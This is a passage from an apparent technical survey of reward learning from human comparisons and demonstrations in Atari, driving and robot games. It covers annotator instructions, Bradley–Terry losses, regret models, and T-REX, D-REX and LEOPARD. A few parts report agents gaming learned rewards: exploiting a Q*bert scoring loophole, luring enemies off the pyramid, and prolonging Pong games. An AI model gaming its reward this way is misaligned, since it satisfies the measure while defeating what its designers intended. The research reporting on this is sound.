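A plain comparison doesn't show why the annotator preferred one clip. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, added reasons to comparisons in Car Racing, a driving game seen from above. In the simplest version, annotators mark whether the car is safe in each clip, meaning that it stays off the grass, which is much faster than writing out their reasons. If only one clip is safe, it automatically counts as the preferred one. If both are safe, the annotator picks the better one or calls them equal. If neither is safe, they count as equal.

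The reward model then learns from a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the first clip is certainly better. If the annotator prefers the first clip because only that clip is safe, the number is 1. If both are safe and the annotator prefers the first, it is 0.75. Safety therefore affects the learned reward more than speed does.

Giving a reason took little extra time. The main annotator averaged 7.09 seconds for a plain comparison, 7.36 when the interface also offered "equal", and 7.88 with the safety questions. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the annotator chose from a longer list of reasons and needed 9.07 seconds.

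The agent trained with reasons slowed down for bends and drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on plain comparisons, but it scored significantly lower than the agent trained on comparisons with an "equal" option. With several reasons, the researchers could choose which kind of accident mattered most by changing the weight given to each. For example, when they gave potholes slightly less weight than grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes.

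Reasons also limited the damage from careless answers. When the researchers corrupted 60 percent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the agent trained with reasons still stayed off the grass almost completely. Mistakes about safety were much more harmful, and the agent's performance collapsed once more than 15 percent of the answers about safety were wrong.

A second annotator judged the same 600 pairs. When both annotators gave an answer, they disagreed on about 2 percent of the pairs that contained an unsafe clip and 23 percent of those that did not. People seem to agree more about whether a car is on the grass than about which of two safe drivers is better. An agent trained on the second annotator's answers scored about as well as the first agent and never touched the grass. The evidence comes from only two annotators and one family of driving games, but the time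 measurements suggest that a short list of reasons is worth trying wherever one kind of failure matters more than others.

The study also tested a simpler kind of feedback than clip comparisons, in which the annotator labelled single moments as good, neutral or unsafe. Labels were faster to give, at 1.66 seconds each, but after about 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons scored considerably higher than agents trained on labels for the same amount of human time.

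### What to tell annotators

In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. An annotator who sees the character heading towards a key may want to encourage it before it has picked anything up. This kind of coaching led the agent into repetitive and useless behaviour in some Atari games.

The instruction also matches how the reward model usually learns. The model adds up the rewards within each clip, and its training relies on the assumption that people prefer the higher total, but people may judge the quality of the decisions instead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose that in one clip the car makes three moves away from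 the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves straight towards the goal and collects no coins, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher total, but the second shows better driving, because the first car now needs six more moves than the second to reach the goal.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether an interface could get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes. People followed the intended rule closely when the interface displayed the relevant total for each clip, but these totals can't be displayed if nobody knows the true rewards. Training people to apply the rule also worked, but when they had to apply it to a new task, their answers no longer fitted one rule, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question takes the least effort, and it made a significant difference in some cases.

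Displaying scores can also make an experiment look better than it is. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the interface showed each clip's true total score above the animation to help five volunteers judge close cases. The paper reports that most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip in some pairs because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy. But the instructions discouraged ties and let volunteers use the score when they were unsure, so their answers partly reflect a score that the agent is supposed to learn without.

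Asking people to look for a particular quality can help. With Ant, a simulated walking robot, Christiano and colleagues asked annotators to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The human answers produced a better agent than synthetic answers based on the true score, even though that score also included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers chose this hint deliberately and all the annotators applied it, which made it easier to control than coaching that each annotator improvises.

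Examples make instructions clearer. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated driving task with a left turn, using five crowd workers who knew nothing about reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved when the workers saw five expert answers with explanations as well as the task description. It improved again when the researchers checked answers against a small set of expert judgments and discarded those that fell below a threshold. Agreement with the experts reached 98 percent, although part of that gain came from discarding bad answers.

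### Choosing which behaviour to show

People can judge only a small part of the agent's play, so picking clips at random seems wasteful. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of people's answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If the models put the chance that a person will prefer the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the person's answer will correct at least one of them, but if all three put it at 0.9, the answer will probably change them little.

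Choosing the clips on which reward models disagree most brought little or no benefit in practice. In some of Christiano and colleagues' own tasks, it did worse than random choice. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement in Atari and slowed reward model training, so they chose clips at random. Kazantzidis and colleagues also saw no significant advantage from other ways of sampling in early tests. This may be because models disagree most about strange or ambiguous clips, which people also find hard to judge.

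The timing of the questions matters more. Ibarz and colleagues asked for 500 answers about the cloned policy's play and spread the other 6,300 over the rest of training, with fewer in each successive round. Christiano and colleagues similarly halved the rate of questions each time the number of training steps doubled. The agent most needs a good reward model at the start, but it keeps reaching new situations that the early answers did not cover.

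Another option is to let a person create the behaviour to be labelled. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a network to simulate the driving game Car Racing so that a person could play inside the simulation. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each gave them enough clips, including some in which the player deliberately drove onto the grass. A rival method computed informative clips automatically but took more than three minutes for each one, or about four hours of waiting in total for its safest agent. When both methods used the same kind of labels, the clips from human play led to higher average scores, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Like cloning, this approach needs someone who can play the game.

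### User studies and open tools

Annotators can also choose comparisons themselves. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges all the recorded behaviour in a circular tree, with similar clips on neighbouring branches. The annotator selects two groups of clips and says which is better, and the software turns that answer into several preferences between individual clips.

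Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this group interface and an ordinary two-clip interface, for 21 minutes each, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. The group interface produced 86.7 percent more preferences, and 10.8 percent of them contradicted the true score, compared with 12.8 percent for the two-clip interface. Agents trained on the preferences it collected scored 60.9 percent higher on average, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Users found the group interface more useful and efficient but harder to use, and one of the most successful participants called the two-clip interface less mentally demanding.

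One answer about two groups can generate many preferences, so the extra preferences do not all come from separate judgments. In simulations where the researchers held the number of preferences equal and let the software choose the groups, group comparisons did worse than ordinary pairs. The tool's main advantage therefore seems to be collecting more preferences in the same time.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used ten simulated robot and driving tasks to compare a wider range of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description. Descriptions, which were scores for groups of similar situations and actions, generally worked best. However, a program calculated these scores from the true reward, and a person might find such groups difficult to score. Because the study had no human annotators, it cannot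 show which kind of feedback makes the best use of their time.

Open tools make such tests easier to run with people. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) shows people samples of an agent's behaviour, accepts several types of feedback and converts them into a common format for training a reward model. Yuan and colleagues' Uni-RLHF platform adds support for many annotators at once. They can compare clips overall or on separate qualities such as speed and stride, rate them, mark key moments or identify important objects on the screen. In Atari games, software first draws boxes around all the objects, so the annotator only has to remove the irrelevant ones.

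Yuan and colleagues used the platform to collect 2,000 human comparisons for each of five Atari games, then trained agents on fixed recordings of play. Agents trained on human answers scored higher on average than agents trained on synthetic ones in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs. The differences were clearest in Breakout, where agents trained on human answers scored 33.5 and the others 3.0, and in Q*bert, where the scores were about 11,300 and 8,200. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that the game score leaves out. Ibarz and colleagues had found that human answers gave clearly worse results than synthetic ones in Breakout, so the advantage may depend on the annotators, their instructions or the way the agent learns.

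## Training a reward model from human comparisons

An annotator says which of two clips is better, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. The reward model learns from these comparisons to predict a reward for each step. Christiano and colleagues set out the standard method in 2017, and later game experiments changed its details more than its principle.

### From an answer to a reward

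In the Atari experiments, the reward model took the last four frames as input, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and output a single number. The network starts with random weights, so its first rewards are meaningless. Training adjusts the weights until the rewards agree with people's comparisons.

To predict an answer, the model scores every step of both clips and adds up the scores within each clip. Call the two sums $R_1$ and $R_2$. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, then gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

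$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters, and equal sums give a probability of 0.5. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Adding up the rewards without a discount assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

Training compares the prediction with the person's actual answer, using the cross-entropy loss:

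$$-\mu \log P - (1-\mu)\log(1-P)$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second, and 0.5 if they called the clips equal.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 in one clip and 0.4 in another. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the first clip a 0.69 probability of being preferred. If the annotator picks the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator picks the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. If the annotator answers "equal", the loss is the average of the two, 0.77.

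When the annotator picks the first clip, training raises the predicted rewards in that clip and lowers those in the other. Every step in a clip gets the same adjustment, because all steps count equally in the sum and the annotator doesn't say which one decided the choice. But over thousands of comparisons, broken bricks appear more often in the preferred clips, so the predicted reward for breaking one keeps rising. The background colour appears equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so the increases and decreases in its reward roughly cancel.

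People also sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9P + 0.05$. In the Breakout example, 0.69 becomes 0.67. The change matters more for confident predictions. If the sums differ by 10 and the annotator chooses the wrong answer by mistake, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and training would distort many other rewards to reduce it. With the allowance for random answers, the loss is only about 3. Random answers are right half the time, so the assumption implies that about 5 percent of answers are mistaken. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same formula, found that 5 to 10 percent of their annotators' answers were mistaken.

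### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even a reward model that predicts every answer correctly may have the wrong rewards, because quite different rewards can lead to the same answers.

**Scale.** Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the predictions more confident. In the example above, the difference would grow from 0.8 to 1.6 and the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. The scale of the learned rewards therefore depends on how consistent the annotators are, and doesn't measure how much the task matters. If the answers never conflict, larger rewards always fit them better, so the scale can grow without limit. Jelley and colleagues, whose synthetic annotator made no mistakes, had to add a penalty to keep the rewards from becoming too large.

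Under the Bradley–Terry formula with summed rewards, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. If both clips last 25 steps, adding 1 to every reward raises both sums by 25, so the difference between them and the predicted preference stay the same. The added constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse the task when they don't. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid in which each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every step changes each reward to +1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal.

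The Atari researchers avoided this by not telling the agent when it lost a life or the game ended, so that training looked like one endless episode. Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for doing so, that endings reveal information about the task. In all games except Pong, the synthetic annotator counted an ending as a penalty, which the agent had to learn from comparisons. The penalty didn't always work. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, Ibarz and colleagues' agent never learned to surface, because the penalty was small compared with the points it could earn by staying underwater and shooting.

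A comparison records which clip is better, but not by how much. A synthetic annotator prefers an 11-point clip to a 10-point clip, and it gives the same answer if the better clip is worth 100 points. To learn that 100 points is much more than 11, the reward model needs other comparisons, such as one in which a clip with a single 100-point event beats a clip with five 10-point events.

Some inconsistency in the answers helps show how much better one clip is than another. The Bradley–Terry model infers a small difference in reward if people choose one clip over another 55 percent of the time, and a large difference if they choose it 99 percent of the time. An annotator who always picks the clip with the higher total reward removes this information. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and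 wins otherwise. The gamble is better on average than the safe action if a win is worth 11 points, but worse if a win is worth 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent annotator ranks a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, so the answers don't show whether to gamble.

In the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, players go a long time without scoring. Most pairs of 1.7-second clips therefore contain no points, and the synthetic annotator labels them as ties. Ties still help the reward model learn that ordinary movement has no particular value, but a data set made mostly of ties contains few examples of valuable behavior.

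Ties also make the loss harder to interpret. The lowest possible loss on a tie is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, which the model reaches by giving both clips the same sum. If 80 percent of the answers are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.55. Even a loss far above the minimum doesn't always mean the agent will play badly. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' reward model had a loss more than four times the minimum, but the agent played well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously, so the synthetic annotator often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The model missed these tiny differences but learned that crashes are bad.

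### Safeguards against overfitting

A few thousand comparisons are very little data for a network that reads raw pixels. The network could memorise which clips people preferred instead of learning why, and would then give arbitrary rewards to new play. The Atari experiments used several safeguards against this.

Both teams held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37 percent, from training. They used the loss on these comparisons to control *regularisation*, a penalty on large network weights that discourages complicated fits. Ibarz and colleagues increased the penalty when the held-out loss was more than 50 percent above the training loss, and decreased it when the gap was under 10 percent. This method gives up over a third of the expensive training data, but the researchers didn't have to guess the right penalty for each game.

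Ibarz and colleagues also added random noise to the pixels, so that the network could not rely on exact details of a frame, and penalised large predicted rewards. They used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Both teams blacked out the score display, since the network could otherwise predict rewards from the score instead of from the gameplay.

Christiano and colleagues used the same three reward models to choose clips and to reward the agent. The agent's reward was the average of the *ensemble*'s normalised outputs, which is less affected by mistakes that only one network makes. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random and used a single network.

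Normalising the output deals with the arbitrary scale. In Atari, both teams adjusted the rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. Ibarz and colleagues chose this value by experiment and report that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. They repeated the adjustment every 100,000 agent steps and also set the average reward over the annotated clips to zero. This also fixes the additive constant, but zero is an arbitrary choice, so it doesn't solve the problem of episodes with different lengths. Jelley and colleagues scaled their rewards to lie between 0 and 1, a step they call crucial and often overlooked.

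The comparisons also go out of date as the agent improves. Christiano and colleagues trained on only the latest 3,000 Atari comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence. But the reward model can then forget what it learned about behaviour the agent no longer shows.

### What comparisons achieved without demonstrations

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the agents started from random play, and the reward model and the policy trained side by side.

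In eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, 700 human comparisons were usually enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones, which are generated from the true reward, to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward itself, even though the comparisons contain no additional information. The researchers attribute this to the reward model learning to reward whatever usually comes before success, which gives the agent earlier guidance.

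Atari was harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and results varied widely.

| Game | Result with comparisons instead of the score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the score, even with only 3,300 |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Synthetic comparisons eventually came near the same level, but more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Agents improved a lot but never matched training on the score |
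| Enduro | Human comparisons beat both synthetic comparisons and training on the score |

In most games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. Human answers did better in Enduro. An agent that explores at random in that game hardly ever overtakes another car, so it earns too few points to learn from, but annotators gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking. The human results come from one training run per game, while the others are averages of three, so small differences between them mean little.

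The method also taught agents behaviours that no score measured. Besides the backflip, a simulated two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results are weaker evidence of what untrained annotators could teach.

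When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. The reward model had seen only early play and learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Starting from a cloned policy should reduce this problem, since its first clips already show competent play.

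To check whether comparisons are a good substitute for numerical scores, the researchers also trained some reward models directly on each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better for the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

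### Starting the reward model from the cloned policy

A reward model that starts with random weights has to learn the visual features of the game from a few thousand comparisons. The cloned policy has already learned these features from many more frames of human play. Reusing its network could reduce how much the reward model has to learn from comparisons, but experiments have had mixed results.

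Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, and also copying weights from one to the other, but both made training unstable. Using part of a network trained on small photographs helped slightly in a few games.

The team behind the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house, successfully trained a reward model on annotators' marks, as described in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model had the same architecture as the agent and started from the behavior-cloned agent's weights. While learning from the marks, it also kept training to imitate human players and to match pictures with language. The team found that these extra tasks improved the reward model.

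Jelley and colleagues ran the most direct test, in the console game Bleeding Edge. They froze the weights of a cloned policy and fed its internal representation of each moment into a small new network. That network gave each run of up to 100 steps a single score instead of a reward for every step. The synthetic annotator ranked runs that reached a chosen launch pad highest, followed by those that reached another pad and then those that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher.

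With about 100 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the annotator on more than 90 percent of pairs from 1,400 new runs. With 500,000 comparisons, agreement was close to 100 percent. The researchers compared every pair within a chosen set of runs, so the 100 comparisons came from only about 15 runs and the 500,000 from about 1,000.

For comparison, Jelley and colleagues trained the same kind of small network on random features, made by multiplying each frame's pixels by fixed random numbers. These reward models were less accurate at every data size and varied much more. When the right-hand pad was the goal, their accuracy fell to about 20 percent, worse than guessing, as the number of comparisons grew. In the training data, 84 percent of successful runs to that pad began at the same starting point. The researchers suspect that the model learned to score short runs from there higher, whichever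 pad they reached.

The clone's features were clearly useful, but the test favoured them. The clone had a trained vision network and its features summarised 32 frames of play, while each random feature came from a single untrained layer and one frame. A fairer test would compare the clone's features with a network that had the same architecture and memory but learned only from the human comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that a good clone already contains most of what this reward model needed, but it doesn't show how much worse an ordinary reward model would have been.

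Several differences could explain why copying weights failed in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues' clone learned from a few episodes per game, compared with 9,875 hours of play in Bleeding Edge. The clone also estimated action values, which in the first round of imitation partly reflected random rewards from an untrained reward model. The Atari reward model kept changing along with the policy throughout training, whereas the borrowed weights in Bleeding Edge stayed frozen. In the Playhouse, the imitation task favored keeping what the network had learned. These experiments did not test the explanations against one another, but a large clone with frozen features looks like the safest place to start.

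### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Everything so far assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people look at the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which the player's choices reduced the best total it could still achieve. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

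$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $R$ is the true reward collected in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the total that a perfect player would collect from situation $s$ onwards. Perfect play has a regret of zero. The regret model uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but with the negative of the regret in place of the summed reward.

The two models make opposite predictions for the earlier driving example, in which one car collected coins while moving away from the goal, for a total of −1, and the other drove straight towards it, for a total of −3. Suppose both cars start ten moves from the goal. With 50 points for the goal and 1 point lost per move, perfect play is worth $50 - 10 = 40$. The first car ends 13 moves from the goal, with 37 points still available if there are no more coins, so its regret is $40 - (-1 + 37) = 4$. The second ends seven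 moves from the goal, with 43 points still available, so its regret is $40 - (-3 + 43) = 0$. The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose the first car with probability 0.88, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the second with probability 0.98.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, let them drive the van, and then had them compare short segments of driving. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted these answers better than the summed reward model did, but neither predicted them very well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer a person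 actually gave.

The choice of model mattered more when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, reward models based on regret led to near-perfect driving more often than those based on summed reward. With about 180 or more, both kinds always did. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs that model produced driving worse than random moves.

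Regret is hard to calculate in practice because it depends on $V^*$, which is how well a perfect player would do under the reward that the model is still learning, and so changes with every update. Knox and colleagues could approximate $V^*$ in a small grid, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the calculation as exceedingly difficult and computationally intensive for realistic tasks with continuous situations and actions.

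People have a similar problem, since they need to recognise the best play to notice departures from it. *SP3O* (2026) objects to the assumption that they can, and proposes a model between summed reward and regret. In the model from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a person adds the reward they see in the clip to the reward they believe will follow, even if that belief is mistaken. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge a language model's unfinished answer partly by imagining how it will continue.

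*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the standard method works even if people do judge decisions. When people answer by regret, a model trained on the assumption that they compare summed rewards learns the *advantage* of each action instead of its reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for every other. An agent that treats advantages as rewards gets the highest possible total, zero, by always choosing the best action. So the best policy is still the right one, and the agent gets immediate feedback on every choice.

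This is exact only if the best action in every situation has a learned value of zero. Errors can break that condition. If the values around a closed loop add up to more than zero, the agent may prefer to repeat the loop forever. As with the added constant, the danger is greatest when the agent can choose how long an episode lasts. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) accepts the 2023 explanation but instead uses contrastive preference learning, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

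Another response is to get people to answer in the way the model assumes, for example by rewording the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested rewording with nine people per group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, although the effect was small. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret, perhaps because they were already close to it. In another of their experiments, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted the answers of people trained to add up rewards.

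Training people to judge by summed reward is also not always enough. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in the delivery game, the rewards learned from people's answers still led to relatively poor driving. They attribute this to information that summed rewards leave out, such as the constant.

All the human evidence for regret comes from simple grid games whose rewards the researchers had explained in advance. That evidence is a good reason to distrust clips that end just before something important happens, but not to stop using summed reward in Atari or 3D games, where regret is much harder to calculate. Comparing complete episodes avoids much of the disagreement between the two measures. If two episodes start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance, the one with the higher total reward also has the lower regret.

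## Using demonstrations as evidence about the reward

In the procedure so far, demonstrations train only the policy, and the reward model learns from comparisons. But a demonstration of good play is also evidence of what the person wants, so it can train the reward model too. The difficulty is choosing which other examples of play to rank below the demonstration.

### Automatic labels

The simplest approach is to assume that the demonstrator plays better than the agent. A program pairs a clip of the demonstrator with a clip of the agent and records the demonstration as better, without asking an annotator. The reward model then trains on this *automatic label* as if a person had given it.

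Ibarz and colleagues did this in some of their Atari experiments. The annotator first compared $k$ pairs of clips from the cloned policy's play. The program then matched each of those $2k$ clips with a random demonstration clip, which gave $2k$ extra labels. With $k = 500$, the reward model started with 500 labels from the annotator and 1,000 automatic ones. The program added no more once reinforcement learning began, so by the end of the longest experiment 1,000 of the 7,800 labels were automatic. The automatic labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but did harm in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor. One Minecraft team later trained its reward model on automatic labels alone.

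An automatic label can be wrong even if the demonstrator is much better. A random 1.7-second clip of Breakout may show the expert waiting for the ball, while the agent's clip shows a brick breaking. These errors matter little as long as the demonstrator breaks more bricks overall. But once the agent outplays the demonstrator, most new automatic labels are wrong, and they teach the reward model to penalise whatever the agent does better. Using only the clone's early play, as Ibarz and colleagues did, mostly avoids this problem, but the annotator must then judge later behaviour.

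The reward model may also learn to recognise demonstrations by some irrelevant detail. When Ibarz and colleagues accidentally left the patch that hid the score slightly misaligned between the demonstrations and the agent's own frames, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The misalignment affected the policy, but a reward model that has to distinguish the two kinds of clip could learn the same difference directly.

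### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be compared with each other. Most *inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible play, so a mediocre demonstrator produces a mediocre agent. This approach also leaves the reward badly underdetermined, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) points out that even unlimited expert recordings are not enough to rank all other behaviour.

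A ranking of demonstrations from worst to best supplies some of the missing information. Suppose three recordings of Breakout break 5, 12 and 30 bricks. A reward model whose reward rises with the number of broken bricks will fit this ranking, and it will give a higher reward for breaking 60, though no recording shows that many.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes T-REX, a method that learns a reward model from ranked demonstrations. The researchers took 12 episodes per game from partly trained agents, ranked them by true score, and trained the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Twelve episodes give only 66 pairs, so in most games they cut 6,000 pairs of shorter clips from the episodes. The clip from the better episode never started earlier than the clip from the worse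 one, which encouraged the model to give more reward as the game progressed. A new agent then learned from this reward, without seeing the demonstrators' actions.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a follow-up that does without the ranking as well. D-REX clones a policy from unranked demonstrations, then deliberately makes the clone play worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In Atari, 2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the actions were random, with 20 episodes at each level. D-REX ranks episodes with fewer random actions higher and passes the ranking to T-REX.

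The two experiments used different demonstrations, so each method has its own column for the best demonstration. The agents' scores are averages for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
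| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX and D-REX usually beat the best demonstration, but their Q*bert scores are misleading. The D-REX agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and the T-REX agent repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the pyramid. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games over wins. The T-REX agent never scored in Hero, where the player must find a way through a maze while rescuing people and avoiding enemies.

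T-REX also worked with some human data. Trained on novice players' recordings, ranked by score, it beat the best recording in three of five games but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. In another test, online workers watched pairs of the original episodes and ranked them. The majority answer matched the true scores for 59 percent of pairs in Enduro, the lowest rate, and 88 percent in Breakout, the highest. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, though it scored almost nothing in Enduro.

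The demonstrations were weak, which made them easier to beat. Those that Ibarz and colleagues used were on average 38 times better by score. The D-REX paper proves a condition under which the new agent is certain to outplay the demonstrations:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the gap in expected discounted reward between perfect play and the average demonstration. On the right, $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the features of the game that the agent encounters differ from those a perfect player would encounter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reward errors of up to 0.01 per step contribute $2 \times 0.01 / 0.01 = 2$ to the right side. Even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero, the guarantee then applies only when the demonstrator falls short of perfect play by more than 2 points,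 which excludes demonstrators who are close to perfect.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises two objections. First, more noise may not always mean worse play in complex tasks, although it nearly always did in the games the D-REX researchers checked. Second, both methods freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. The agent may then reach situations that no demonstration covers, with no annotator comparing new clips to correct the reward.

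### Feedback as a choice

Rankings, comparisons and automatic labels all use much the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended it to almost anything a person does to influence an agent. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options $C$, in which options with higher reward are more likely:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

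Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. A comparison is a choice between two clips, and in this case the formula with $\beta = 1$ is the Bradley–Terry model. Switching off a robot is a choice between letting it continue and making it stop where it is, so the robot can infer from being switched off that its next actions would have been worse than standing still.

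On this view, a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, so the sum in the denominator covers every possible behaviour. A 1.7-second Atari clip with 18 possible actions at each of 25 steps has $18^{25}$, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$, possible action sequences. Computing the reward for most of them also requires simulating them. Researchers therefore estimate the sum from a sample, or approximate it from behaviour close to the demonstration.

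Nobody observes the set of options a player chose from, either. If the player was physically too slow to make the best move, the formula counts the missing move as evidence that the player did not want it. Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set of options can lead to inferring the wrong reward.

### LEOPARD: demonstrations and comparisons in one loss

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, replace the impossible sum with a sum over behaviour the program has already recorded. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown who worked on T-REX and D-REX.) Their method, LEOPARD, expresses feedback as *partial orderings*, which rank some pieces of behaviour above others and leave the rest unranked. A comparison orders two clips. Every positive demonstration ranks above every agent episode, and a person can also rank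 the positive demonstrations against each other. Negative demonstrations, which show what not to do, rank below every agent episode.

The probability of all the feedback, given a reward model $R$, is

$$P = \prod_{j} \prod_{i} \frac{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k <_j \tau_i} e^{\beta_j R(\tau_k)}}$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the total predicted reward of episode or clip $\tau_i$, and $\tau_k <_j \tau_i$ means that ordering $j$ places $\tau_k$ below $\tau_i$. Each piece of behaviour competes only with those ranked below it. If there are none, its factor is 1. Training minimises $-\ln P$, plus a penalty on sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

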